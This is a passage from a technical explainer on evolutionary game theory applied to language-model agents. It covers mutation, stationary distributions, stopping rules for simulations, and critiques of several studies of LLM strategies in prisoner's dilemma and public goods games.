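Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt is an exception. With errors, its aggressive agents took over in 40% of runs from an equal start and in 77% from eight places. These figures are about three and five standard errors above their baselines, so the aggressive strategies had a real advantage.

### What more runs cannot fix

The standard errors reflect only the randomness in the Moran process. Every run for a given model and prompt uses the same 75 strategies, and the model might write a different set if prompted again. Five thousand runs would estimate the outcome for those 75 strategies more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much the result varies between sets.

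The set of strategies can affect the outcome, as an error in the first version of Zúñiga Bolívar's study shows. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets were incomplete, with 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. After Zúñiga Bolívar regenerated them in full, the most common ending for one of the two prompts changed from neutral to cooperative. The figures above come from the corrected version.

Translating strategies into code adds another source of variation. Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o code every strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar first had each model code its own, so differences between models could partly reflect programming skill. In *Not a Monolith*, GPT-5.4 Mini coded the strategies of all four Chinese models, and a different model recoded about a tenth of them as a check. After this recoding, the most common ending switched between cooperative and neutral for five of the twelve combinations of model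 and prompt, but the share of aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 percentage points.

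## Letting new strategies keep arriving

A Moran run without mutation always ends with one type, because copying can't bring back a type that has died out. Mutation can reintroduce lost types. Suppose each agent has a small chance in every generation of switching to a random strategy, much as a user might try an unfamiliar model. A few tit-for-tat players will then sometimes appear in a population of defectors, or a few defectors in a population of tit-for-tat players. Mutations can take the population out of any state, so no state is absorbing and no type takes over permanently. A tester can still measure how much of its time the population spends in each state.

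These shares of time are the stationary distribution. Miękisz explains that if mutation lets the population get from any state to any other, there is exactly one such distribution, so the starting population doesn't affect the long-run shares. A tester can calculate the shares from the fact that, in the long run, the population enters each state as often as it leaves it.

### Cooperation for 91% of the time

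Suppose a population is always either cooperative or defecting. In each generation, a cooperative population has a 1/1000 chance of breaking down, and a defecting one has a 1/100 chance of recovering. If c is the long-run share of time in cooperation, breakdowns and recoveries balance when

c × 1/1000 = (1−c) × 1/100,

which gives c = 10/11, or about 91%. Cooperative periods last 1,000 generations on average and defecting periods last 100.

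A short run can give a very different result. A run that starts in defection has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of staying there for 50 generations. On average, runs that start in defection spend only 21% of their first 50 generations in cooperation. A run that starts in cooperation has a 95% chance of staying there for 50 generations. Two testers who start from different populations would therefore probably report opposite results, and neither result would be close to the long-run figure of 91%.

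After t generations, a run that started in defection is cooperative with probability

10/11 × (1 − 0.989ᵗ),

where 0.989 is 1 minus the two chances of switching. This probability is 39% after 50 generations and 61% after 100, and it takes about 410 generations to get within one percentage point of 91%.

### When mutation becomes rare

The stationary distribution usually depends on the mutation rate. To remove this dependence, theorists often look for the states that still take up a positive share of the time in the limit as the rate approaches zero. They call these states stochastically stable, a concept that Miękisz traces to Foster and Young.

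In this limit, the outcome depends on how many mutations each change requires. Suppose recovery takes one mutation and has a chance of ε, while breakdown takes two simultaneous mutations and has a chance of 10ε². An ε of 1/100 gives the chances used above. With an ε of 1/1000, cooperation's share rises to 99%, and it approaches 100% as ε shrinks, so only cooperation is stochastically stable. But defecting periods now last 1,000 generations on average instead of 100, so the long-run result takes much longer to appear. If both changes took one mutation, their chances would shrink in proportion, cooperation's share would stay at 91%, and both states would be stochastically stable.

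The same count works for tit for tat and always defect. With 100 agents and a δ of 0.9, tit for tat outscores always defect once at least eight agents play it. If the higher-scoring type always grows, eight mutations can turn a population of defectors into one of tit-for-tat players, while the reverse takes 93. Tit for tat is therefore the stochastically stable outcome of the two. But if all eight mutants have to appear in the same generation, a mutation chance of 1% per agent produces them only about once in 120,000 generations. At 0.1%, it takes about six trillion generations, which is too many to simulate.

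In a Moran process, even a lone newcomer can take over by chance, without further mutations. When mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions, the share of time the population spends as each type is proportional to that type's chance of taking over from a single agent. In a population of twelve using Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies, a lone cooperative agent has a 41.3% chance of taking over and a lone aggressive agent has a 0.21% chance. The population would therefore be cooperative 99.5% of the time. A tester can calculate this from the payoff table without running a simulation.

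Miękisz warns that stochastic stability can mislead when the population is large and the mutation rate is fixed. The population is then rarely in any one exact state, because some agents have nearly always just mutated. In the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, which has 1,024 genes, only about 8% of generations pass without a mutation. A better measure is how often the population is mostly of one type.

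Even the favoured type can change with population size and mutation rate. Miękisz describes a game with two equilibria, one with higher payoffs and one that is safer against an opponent who picks at random. If each agent plays one random opponent per generation and the population is large enough, the higher-payoff equilibrium is stochastically stable. But the population spends nearly all its time in the safer equilibrium if it is made larger still while the mutation rate stays fixed, however low that rate is.

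### From defection to cooperation and back

With three strategies, a population can keep cycling among them. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that finite populations moved from always defect to tit for tat, then to always cooperate, and then back to always defect.

The first step needs some luck, as the previous section showed. Once tit for tat has taken over, always cooperate earns the same score, so its share can drift up or down. In a population of 100, a single agent playing always cooperate has a one in 44 chance of spreading to 44 agents, assuming no defector appears first. With 44 or more of them, a single defector would outscore everyone else, and defection can return.

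Always cooperate can also replace tit for tat without drift. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that tit for tat is more complicated and may carry a payoff penalty. Imhof and colleagues included a small penalty of this kind, which gives always cooperate a steady advantage once the defectors are gone.

Always defect was the only strict Nash equilibrium in their model, meaning it was the only strategy that scored higher against itself than any other strategy scored against it. Yet the population could spend almost all of its time playing tit for tat. The takeover formula from the previous section shows how this can happen even without the extra cost. The next table assumes a δ of 0.9 and mutations so rare that each newcomer takes over or dies out before the next one arrives.

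| Agents | Time in always defect | Time in tit for tat | Time in always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6% | 79.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | practically all | almost none | almost none |

Among 100 agents, tit for tat prevails most of the time because the population is slow to leave it. A lone unconditional cooperator takes over from tit for tat 1% of the time, while a lone tit-for-tat player takes over from always defect 4.2% of the time. This reverses in larger populations. The chance of leaving tit for tat by drift falls in inverse proportion to population size, but the chance of escaping defection falls exponentially, because tit for tat must spread by luck to more agents before it starts to outscore defection.

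### How often agents experiment

Assuming that mutation is rare simplifies calculation but can give misleading results. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, cite experiments in which people tried new strategies far more often than the rare-mutation formulas allow. They studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. Their three-strategy model replaces tit for tat with generous tit for tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. They proved that if mutation is rare enough, a large population spends virtually all its time in always defect, regardless of how much a cooperator gives up or how generous the forgiving strategy is.

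They then simulated 100 agents with a cost of 0.7 for a benefit of 1, and a 10% chance of forgiving a defection. When agents switched to a random strategy in 0.4% of updates or fewer, nearly all of them defected nearly all the time. At about 2.5% to 6%, generous tit for tat was the most common strategy and about 90% of moves were cooperative.

Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons why mutation can help cooperation. First, it keeps adding generous players to a population of defectors, so the generous players are more likely to reach the number at which cooperation pays. Second, it keeps a few defectors in a generous population. These defectors harm unconditional cooperators more than they harm generous tit for tat, so always cooperate no longer spreads by drift. Removing every defector from a cooperative population would therefore make it easier for defection to return.

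Too much mutation also harms cooperation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, used the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a grid of 1,024 players. Each player had five genes, which set its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. With a mutation chance of 0.5% per gene, the players evolved to cooperate, but at 5% they evolved to defect. When the researchers changed the rate mid-run, the population soon switched behaviour.

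This result is closer to those of Tkadlec and colleagues when the mutation rates are converted from per gene to per player. With five genes, about 2.5% of new players have at least one mutation at the lower rate, and about 23% at the higher rate. Tkadlec and colleagues also found cooperation at a few percent and widespread defection at somewhat higher rates. Iliopoulos and colleagues attribute the switch to defection to uncertainty, because the more often new players differ from their parents, the less a player can rely on facing the strategies it has adapted to. The exact boundaries differ between models, so a tester who doesn't know how often users will experiment should repeat the simulation at several rates.

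### A way out of every equilibrium

García and van Veelen (2018) argue in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the drift from tit for tat to always cooperate is one case of a general weakness, because every Nash equilibrium of the game with a random ending is vulnerable to what they call an indirect invasion. A first mutant earns exactly as much as the current population, so it can spread by drift. Once it is common, a second mutant that would have failed against the original population can succeed.

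A suitable first mutant exists because a strategy includes instructions that its own population never uses. When everyone cooperates, a tit for tat player never retaliates, so a mutant without the instruction to retaliate behaves the same way and scores just as many points.

A population can move away from defection in a similar way. *Suspicious tit for tat* defects in the first round and then copies its opponent, so among defectors it behaves like always defect. A newcomer that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent would get 8.1 points against always defect at a δ of 0.9, less than the 10 that defectors get against each other. Against suspicious tit for tat, the newcomer is exploited in the first round, but both players then cooperate until the match ends, and it gets 27 points. If suspicious tit for tat has drifted to just over 10% of the population, the newcomer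 outscores the defectors and can spread.

To test whether this happens, García and van Veelen simulated strategies written as small programs. Mutations could add or delete parts of a program or change its instructions, so in principle any program of this kind could appear. The matches had a δ of 0.75 and a temptation payoff of 4, and each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of mutating. García and van Veelen counted a change of state only when it involved the strategies that made up at least 90% of the population, because otherwise every short-lived mutant would have counted as a change.

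Large populations spent almost all their time in Nash equilibria, but they kept moving between cooperative and defecting ones. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the changes in populations of more than 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Passing an equilibrium check therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI agent's strategy will last once new strategies can arrive.

The argument shows that a cooperative equilibrium has a way out, but not how soon a population will find it, and an equilibrium that lasts a million generations may be good enough. The argument also holds only if mutation can produce the necessary strategies. García and van Veelen conclude that how agents explore new strategies matters more for cooperation than how sophisticated the strategies are, because even a very sophisticated strategy has a way out.

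### Extortion in small and large populations

Extortion strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, look like an exception because they never average less than their partner in a long match. An extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in the last round. These probabilities guarantee that its gain above the 1 point for mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its partner's gain.

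With a multiple of three, an extortioner playing against always cooperate averages 3.73 points a round and its partner averages 1.91, so they gain 2.73 and 0.91 over a baseline of 1 point. The partner can't do better by retaliating, since any loss to the extortioner also lowers the partner's own score. But when two such extortioners meet, each would have to gain three times as much as the other. That is possible only if neither gains anything, so both get 1 point.

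In a large population of extortioners, each extortioner therefore averages about 1 point, while a lone unconditional cooperator averages 1.91. The cooperator has the highest score in the population even though it loses every match. In a population of two or three, extortioners score higher because the match against the cooperator makes up a larger share of their average. With four agents the two types tie, and with five or more the cooperator scores higher.

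Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found the same dependence on population size when strategies could evolve. Extortioners could persist in very small populations but were only temporary in large ones. Among defectors, extortioners earn the same as everyone else, so they can spread by drift. Once they are common, players do better by giving in to them, and the population moves on to generous strategies that never score more than their partners. Unconditional cooperators can then replace the generous players, which lets defectors spread and the cycle start again.

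Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations that excluded extortioners and strategies close to them. The average payoff fell at every population size they tried, and in large populations cooperation became almost impossible to reach. A tester who removed extortionate agents early because they harm their partners could therefore make the long-run outcome worse. The risk depends on which other strategies are available, since tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat can also help a population escape defection.

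### Axelrod and Probst on exploitative strategies

In 1987, Axelrod let new strategies evolve. His programs could base each move on the previous three rounds, which allows 2⁷⁰ strategies. According to Binmore, Axelrod ran 40 simulations of 50 generations each, and exploitative strategies were thriving at the end of 11 of them. These strategies, which Binmore calls "mean machines", defect first to test whether the opponent can be exploited, and begin to cooperate only if it can't be.

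Binmore reports that Axelrod thought the mean machines would have faded in longer runs, once they had eliminated the players they exploited. HARRINGTON had died out this way in Axelrod's earlier simulation. The argument assumes that nothing replaces the exploited players and that the exploiters do badly without them.

Probst later ran many more simulations for much longer, without a tight limit on how complicated a strategy could be. Binmore reports that the result was the opposite: the early success of simple reciprocators such as tit for tat faded, and mean machines prevailed. Tat for tit, described earlier, is the simplest mean machine. It does well against its own kind, so it doesn't depend on players it can exploit, though mutation can keep supplying them.

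A small supply of unconditional cooperators can make it easier for tat for tit to displace tit for tat. At a δ of 0.9, tat for tit needs about 46% of the population to do this. The threshold falls to 38% if mutation keeps 5% of the population as unconditional cooperators, and to 30% if it keeps 10%. A rare tat-for-tit player still can't invade a population made up mostly of tit for tat, but chance or a series of neutral mutants doesn't have to raise tat for tit's share as much before it can take over.

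Axelrod's prediction could hold for a closed population whose exploiters do badly against each other. Probst's runs are better evidence about an open population, because they continued past the point where Axelrod stopped. Binmore, a firm critic of Axelrod, takes Probst's result as proof that evolution shouldn't be expected to favour strategies that never defect first. García and van Veelen's argument makes even that conclusion too final. Mean machines may prevail much of the time, but if a population can leave every equilibrium, they can't hold it permanently either.

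Short runs were common in this early research. García and van Veelen describe a 1993 study by David Fogel in which cooperation emerged from a population of defectors. Most of its runs lasted 200 generations and a few lasted 1,000, too short to check whether cooperation would later collapse. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations ran for up to 90,000 generations and showed repeated cycles. Even Axelrod's short runs contained some collapses and recoveries.

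### 512 simulated users

The 2026 study by Willis and colleagues applies constant mutation to strategies written by language models. Its 512 simulated users each pair one of three models with a selfish or a collective instruction, and both choices can mutate. In every generation, the agents play in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares scores with one other user and may copy that user's model and instruction.

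The agents play three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. The third game is the harvesting game from the first section. Willis and colleagues ran each combination of game and group size 100 times, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

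| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with the collective instruction, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with the collective instruction, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

The 23% in the collective risk game is worse than it looks, because the evolved population would have done about as well if nobody had ever contributed. Welfare would be 24% if all 64 agents defected in every round. The lowest total occurs instead when the group falls just one contribution short, since many agents then contribute for nothing.

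Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them, by chance, consist entirely of collective agents. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, one in 16 groups of four will contain only collective agents, and the high payoffs in these groups give other users a reason to copy their members. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion, so a collective agent in a large group will almost always be grouped with selfish agents that benefit from its contributions.

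If payoffs had no effect, mutation would keep half of the users collective in the long run. The 40% in the public goods game is below that, so the collective instruction was at a disadvantage there even in groups of four. The collective share was above half only in the common-stock game with groups of four, and by just 6 percentage points.

Mutation may also account for many of the collective users who remain in the large groups. A user copies another with the same score half the time, and even the largest possible difference in scores raises this chance only to 73%, so poor performers disappear slowly. If collective agents always scored 0.05 less than selfish ones on the study's payoff scale from 0 to 1, mutation would still keep them at about 9% of the population. A share of 9% or 11% is therefore no evidence that some users gain by choosing the collective instruction.

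The repeated runs gave similar results. The standard errors for welfare are at most about one percentage point. With 100 runs, this means that single runs typically differed from the average by about 10 points or less. The spread would have been several times larger if some runs had ended in near-full cooperation and others in near-full defection. When Willis and colleagues varied the strength of selection, the figures changed, but larger groups still had a greater risk of poor outcomes.

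The study describes its analysis as "structural rather than predictive", meaning that it identifies the states that copying favours but not how soon real users would reach them. It also leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which would slow copying and could give other reasons more influence over which model users choose.

### Which strategies can arrive

A long-run share of time holds only for the set of strategies that mutation can produce. The cycle of Imhof and colleagues has two cooperative strategies and one that defects, so choosing strategies at random would make two-thirds of the agents cooperative. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, call such a set biased. They compared it with the full set of strategies that react only to the opponent's last move, which includes odd ones such as cooperating once and then always defecting.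 Using the smaller set modestly overestimated cooperation, but reciprocity still worked with the full set.

In another game, changing which strategies were available reversed the result. Players could contribute to a common pot, refuse to contribute, or stay out for a small guaranteed payoff, and some contributors also gave up some of their payoff to punish those who didn't contribute. With only these four strategies, punishment kept cooperation going. When every kind of player could punish every other kind, the set grew to 24 strategies and cooperation collapsed. When players who stayed out could neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remained and cooperation returned.

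García and Traulsen recommend starting from a clear description of what agents can observe and do, then including every strategy that this description allows. That doesn't always mean using the largest set of strategies. For example, if players who stay out can't see who contributed, it is reasonable to assume that they can't punish anyone. Even a strategy that is rare in the results can matter, as suspicious tit for tat does when it helps a population of defectors move away from defection.

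The chance of each mutation also matters. Most models make every new strategy equally likely, whatever the agent's previous strategy. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tried other plausible patterns in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game with punishment, and cooperation fell in both. Tkadlec and colleagues, however, made mutations to always defect more likely than mutations to the other two strategies and still found a range of mutation rates that favoured cooperation.

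Willis and colleagues let users try the selfish and collective instructions equally often. If users tried the selfish one three times as often, the share of collective users expected if payoffs had no effect would drop from 50% to 25%. Their six types also leave out users who write more specific instructions, such as "contribute only while most of the group does." A tester can add such types and rerun the simulation, but the result will still apply only to the types included and the assumed chance that users try each one.

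## Deciding when a run has settled

Takeover chances and long-run shares of time describe where a process eventually leads, but a tester has only a finite run and must choose when to read the result. Testers usually stop after a fixed number of generations, when one type has taken over, or when nothing seems to be changing, or they average the last stretch of the run. Each method can give a wrong answer for different reasons.

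### A fixed number of generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), language models play a game in which they can give resources to one another. The agents with the fewest resources drop out after each generation, and the run ends after ten generations.

A fixed length makes the amount of computation predictable and prevents a tester from stopping when a favoured agent is ahead. But a length of ten generations isn't based on how fast the population changes. In the earlier replicator run that starts with 70% of the population playing always cooperate, that strategy leads at generation 5, always defect leads at generation 10, and tit for tat leads at generation 20.

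### Stopping at takeover

Willis and colleagues used this rule in 2025, and Zúñiga Bolívar kept it in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Without mutation, a takeover is final, so a problem arises only when some runs take too long and the tester drops them.

If everyone in a population of twelve scores the same, a lone newcomer should take over in one run out of twelve, or 8.3% of the time. The next table gives the exact results for a Moran process when the tester sets a step limit and ignores the runs that reach it.

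| Step limit | Runs still unfinished | Takeovers among finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 3% | 7.2% |
| None | None | 8.3% |

The newcomer can disappear at the first step, but a successful takeover needs at least eleven steps and takes 132 on average. A low step limit therefore captures most of the failures but misses most of the successes. With a limit of 50 steps, a type with no disadvantage looks very weak.

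Counting the unfinished runs as failures doesn't help much. *DyPy* (2020) describes a game simulation library with a function that reports how often a type dominates after a chosen number of generations. With a limit of 100 steps, this method would give 3.5% in the example above. *DyPy* advises running the simulation until the type has taken over or the population has reached some other equilibrium. In its own example, the simulated chance was 0.79 and the calculated chance was 0.8.

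A tester who can't wait for every run to finish can report a range. At 100 steps, the chance of takeover is 3.5% if none of the unfinished runs would have ended in takeover and 13.9% if all of them would have. At 200 steps, the range narrows to between 7.0% and 9.6%.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for setting the limit. In this example, 39% of successful takeovers take longer than the average, and 6% take more than twice as long. *When the mean is not enough* (2015) found that takeover times in evolutionary games can be widely spread and skewed.

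Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Nowak (2017), in *Faster Monte-Carlo Algorithms for Fixation Probability of the Moran Process*, give a safer way to set the limit. Suppose runs last at most L steps on average, whatever population they start from. Then at least half of them finish within 2L steps, at least half of the rest finish within the next 2L, and so on. For twelve agents with equal scores, L is 94, so at most one run in 1,000 is still going after 1,880 steps. Chatterjee and colleagues also skip every step in which an agent replaces another of its own type, which saves time without affecting which type wins. With eight cooperative and four aggressive agents using Claude's strategies, that would skip 59% of the steps.

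When two types can coexist for billions of steps, no practical run length is long enough. Zhou and Qian point out that the population's behaviour before takeover is the better description in such cases.

### Stopping when nothing changes

A population can change very slowly before it changes a lot. The earlier replicator run, which started with 79% always cooperate, 10% always defect and 11% tit for tat, had 93.2% defectors in both generation 10 and generation 20, but tit for tat eventually won. The population was close to the point where tit for tat and always defect earn the same, so neither could gain on the other quickly.

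When chance affects a run, a period without change may only mean that a rare event hasn't happened yet. In the two-state example from the previous section, a defecting population has a 60% chance of continuing to defect for another 50 generations, even though the population cooperates 91% of the time in the long run.

A tester can judge whether a run has settled better from the scores during a quiet period than from the quiet period alone. If one type still earns more than another, the population is probably still changing, however slowly. If all the types present earn the same, the tester can add a few agents of a missing type and see whether they spread.

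### Averaging the last generations

If mutation never stops, the population never reaches a final state, so an average over many generations is more reliable than a reading from a single generation. The 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, for example, averages over the last 100 generations.

An average across runs can describe an outcome that no run produces. In the two-state example, 61% of the runs that start in defection are cooperative after 100 generations. Every run is either cooperative or defecting, so a report of "61% cooperation" would wrongly suggest a mixed population. The split would show in the standard error, which with 100 runs would be about 5 points, the largest possible for an average of 61%.

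The 2026 study's welfare results are much more reliable than its ranking of models, because the runs agreed closely on welfare but much less on which models users ended up with. In the collective risk game with groups of four, an average of 38% of users ended up with a selfish GPT-5.4 Mini and 31% with a selfish Claude Haiku 4.5. Both averages have a standard error of 2 points over 100 runs, so single runs typically differed from the average by about 20 points, and Claude could easily have come first in any one run. Welfare in the same game typically varied by less than 5 points between runs.

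A window of 100 generations is too short to average out this variation, because chance leads last longer than that. If payoffs made no difference, mutation would take about 185 generations to halve a model's lead. The last 100 generations of a run are therefore closer to one measurement than to 100 independent measurements.

The spread could mean that the runs settled on different mixes, or that they all wandered around the same one. One of the study's extra experiments suggests wandering, at least in the common-stock game with groups of four. Users with a selfish Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 41%, again with a standard error of 2 points. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, the average rose to 87% and its standard error fell below half a point. If the runs had been heading for different outcomes, stronger selection would probably have kept their results apart.

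### Six checks

A tester can catch most of these errors with a few checks, starting with the one that reveals the most.

One way to test whether runs have settled is to start some from opposite populations, such as all cooperators and all defectors, and see whether their results converge. In the two-state example, the two groups of runs differ by 58 percentage points after 50 generations, 33 after 100 and 1 after about 410. If the results remain different, either the runs are too short or there is more than one lasting outcome. If they converge, it no longer matters which of the two populations a run started from, though both groups could still be in a mixture that will eventually break down.

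Without mutation, runs that start from different populations don't have to reach the same outcome. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's prose strategies, Zúñiga Bolívar found that aggressive agents took over in 24% of runs when the population started evenly split and in 65% when they started with eight of the twelve places. These runs had all finished, so the gap is a real result that longer runs wouldn't close.

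The next check is to double the length of the run. If the answer changes, the original run was too short. If it doesn't, the population may still be changing slowly, as in the replicator run above, where tit for tat rose only from 6.3% to 6.8% between generations 10 and 20. Tracking every type and doubling the length more than once helps detect such slow changes.

The next step is to compare successive windows, such as generations 1,001 to 1,500 and generations 1,501 to 2,000. A difference larger than the usual variation between runs shows a trend. Matching windows can't rule out a rare switch, because a cooperative period that lasts 1,000 generations on average will often fill both. The windows also have to be longer than a typical chance lead, which for the 2026 study means several hundred generations.

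Plotting the leader and its margin against the stopping time is a useful check, and it takes very little work if the tester has recorded every generation. The plot shows whether stopping earlier would have changed the winner, but it can't show who would have led if the run had continued.

Researchers should report the number of unfinished runs alongside the finished ones. A large number means that the takeover figures depend on the step limit. A small number can still matter if takeovers are rare. If 2% of the finished runs end in an aggressive takeover and another 2% of all runs are unfinished, the true takeover rate could be about twice as high.

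Finally, if there are few enough possible populations, researchers can solve the equations instead of simulating, and then they need no stopping rule. This is easy for twelve agents of three types, which have 91 possible populations. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares methods for finding takeover chances, takeover times and stationary distributions. *When the mean is not enough* reports that the computing time for simulations can grow exponentially with population size, while the time for its own calculation grows much more slowly.

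The 512 users and six types in the 2026 study can form about 300 billion populations, so simulation is the realistic choice there. For a large population without chance, a tester can instead calculate which way each type's share moves from every mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mapped these movements for their three types of agent, showing all the mixes where the population could settle. Even an exact solution depends on the accuracy of the payoffs, which are estimated from a limited number of matches.

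Longer runs also can't replace more runs. In an earlier version of his study, with 100 runs per condition, Zúñiga Bolívar found that random errors made cooperative takeovers more common for one set of Gemini 3.1 Pro's strategies. With 500 runs, errors made takeovers less common for that set, as they did for most of the others.

### Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let language models compete in an evolving population with well-known strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Most of their tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each of twelve types. Ten types were ordinary programs, and two were models from Google and OpenAI. Every agent played every other, and the types then gained or lost copies according to their average score per move.

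Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a "basic" pair of models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with either a 10% or a 25% chance of the match ending after each round. They ran an "advanced" pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance. In another run with the advanced pair, they put an agent that chose its moves at random back into the population in every phase. The last run had 20 agents, with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, a random agent and a Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent is a program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and chooses the best reply.

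Each run had five phases, including the starting population, so the population changed at most four times. Each condition ran only once. The next table lists the most common type in each phase after the first and how many copies it had.

| Run | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | Grim trigger, 3 | Win-stay lose-shift, 4 | Win-stay lose-shift, 5 | Win-stay lose-shift, 6 |
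| Basic, 25% | All tied, 2 | All tied, 2 | Tit for tat, 3 | Tit for tat, 3 |
| Advanced, 10% | Bayesian, 4 | Bayesian, 5 | Bayesian, 6 | Bayesian, 7 |
| Advanced, 25% | All tied, 2 | All tied, 2 | All tied, 2 | All tied, 2 |
| Advanced, 75% | Gemini and suspicious tit for tat, 4 | Gemini, 8 | Gemini, 17 | Gemini, 16 |
| Mutation, 10% | Gemini, 3 | Four types tied, 3 | Bayesian and generous tit for tat, 4 | Bayesian and generous tit for tat, 4 |
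| Three companies, 10% | Bayesian, Gemini and GPT-4o mini, 5 | The same, 5 | Bayesian and Gemini, 6 | Bayesian and Gemini, 6 |

In five of the seven runs, either a different type led in the last phase than in phase 2, or fewer types shared the lead. In the three-company run, GPT-4o mini shared first place for two phases and then fell to three copies, the fewest of any surviving type.

### Still growing at the end

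The advanced 10% run stopped while the Bayesian agent was still gaining a copy in every phase. Phase 5 was also the first phase with neither the random agent nor Alternator, a program that alternates between cooperating and defecting whatever its opponent does. Both are easy to exploit. If the Bayesian agent's growth had depended on exploiting them, it might have stopped soon afterwards, as HARRINGTON's did in Axelrod's simulation. If the agent also did better than the remaining types, it might have taken over. The run had only four updates, which are too few to show which would have happened.

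The mutation run happens to repeat the start of the plain run, with the same 24 agents and the same chance of a match ending. In the plain run, the Bayesian agent went from two copies to four after the first phase. In the mutation run, it stayed at two and Gemini gained a copy. Putting back one random agent can't explain the whole difference. The rest comes from chance, since match lengths were random and the models could choose different moves in the same situation.

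Gemini finished the plain run with two copies and GPT-4o mini with three. In the mutation run, Gemini finished with three and GPT-4o mini with two, according to Payne and Alloui-Cros's table, though their text gives Gemini four. They see the change as evidence that Gemini adapts better to a noisy environment, but a difference of one agent between single runs is too small to support that claim. The mutation run is also weak evidence about new strategies in general, because only the random agent could return after dying out.

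In the 75% run, only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat were left by phase 4. Gemini then fell from 17 copies to 16, and suspicious tit for tat rose from 7 to 8. By then Gemini nearly always defected, and suspicious tit for tat keeps defecting while its opponent does. If Gemini had never cooperated, both would have earned 1 point per round, so we can't tell from this run which of the two would last. But there was no obvious way for cooperation to return unless new types were introduced.

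### How rounding can hold a population still

The advanced 25% run showed no change, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as a stable equilibrium. Their rule for updating the population suggests a simpler explanation. The rule divides a type's score by the average score of all types, squares the result, multiplies it by the type's number of copies and rounds to the nearest whole number.

A type with two copies therefore gains a third by rounding only if

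2 × (score ÷ average)² ≥ 2.5,

which requires a score about 12% above average. It loses a copy only if the result is below 1.5, which requires a score about 13% below average. These thresholds are an inference from the published rule, not a finding of the study.

| Copies of a type | Score needed to gain one | Score needed to lose one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% above average | 29% below average |
| 2 | 12% above | 13% below |
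| 7 | 3.5% above | 3.6% below |
| 17 | 1.5% above | 1.5% below |

Suppose one type always scores 10% above average and another 10% below. With two copies each, the rule gives them 2.42 and 1.62 copies, which both round back to two, so their counts can stay the same forever. If the rule kept the fractions and the types kept their relative scores, the better type would have 4.3 copies after four updates and the worse one 0.9.

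After rounding, the program brings the total back to 24 by removing agents from the lowest-scoring type or adding copies of the highest-scoring one. When every type has two copies, this step can't reverse a change caused by rounding, because rounding never adds a copy of the lowest scorer or removes one of the highest. If the program worked as described, an unchanged population means that all twelve types scored between about 13% below and 12% above average in each of the first four phases. Some types may still have been clearly better than others, even though the scores were fairly close.

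Two other runs also show that an unchanged phase is weak evidence that a run has settled. In the basic 25% run, the population stayed the same for three phases before Prober, which defects early to test its opponent, lost a copy and tit for tat gained one. The three-company run had the same population in phases 2 and 3, but then the random agent died out and GPT-4o mini lost two copies.

Payne and Alloui-Cros measure instability by how much the numbers of copies change from one phase to the next. They find less change at an ending chance of 25% than at 10% or 75%, and call 25% an "equilibrium sweet spot". But each of these figures comes from one run, or from one run per pair of models, and rounding hides small changes. They also report that the mutation run was more stable than the plain one, with an average change of 1.58 compared with 1.82. If one more agent had changed type in the last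 phase of the mutation run, its average would have been 1.93, making it the less stable of the two.

Larger populations would reduce the problem. With 20 copies of each type, a score 1.2% above average would be enough to gain a copy. A tester could also avoid the problem without playing new matches, because Payne and Alloui-Cros have published their move-by-move records. In the unchanged 25% run, each pair of different types played 20 matches, and the models had no memory of earlier matches. A tester could therefore average these scores and apply the rule allowing fractions of a copy, from many starting populations and for as many phases as needed. The tester could also resample the matches to see how often the same types survive.

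### What the models did

The study's evidence on how the models played is stronger because it doesn't depend on the population having settled. The table gives the share of moves on which each advanced model cooperated.

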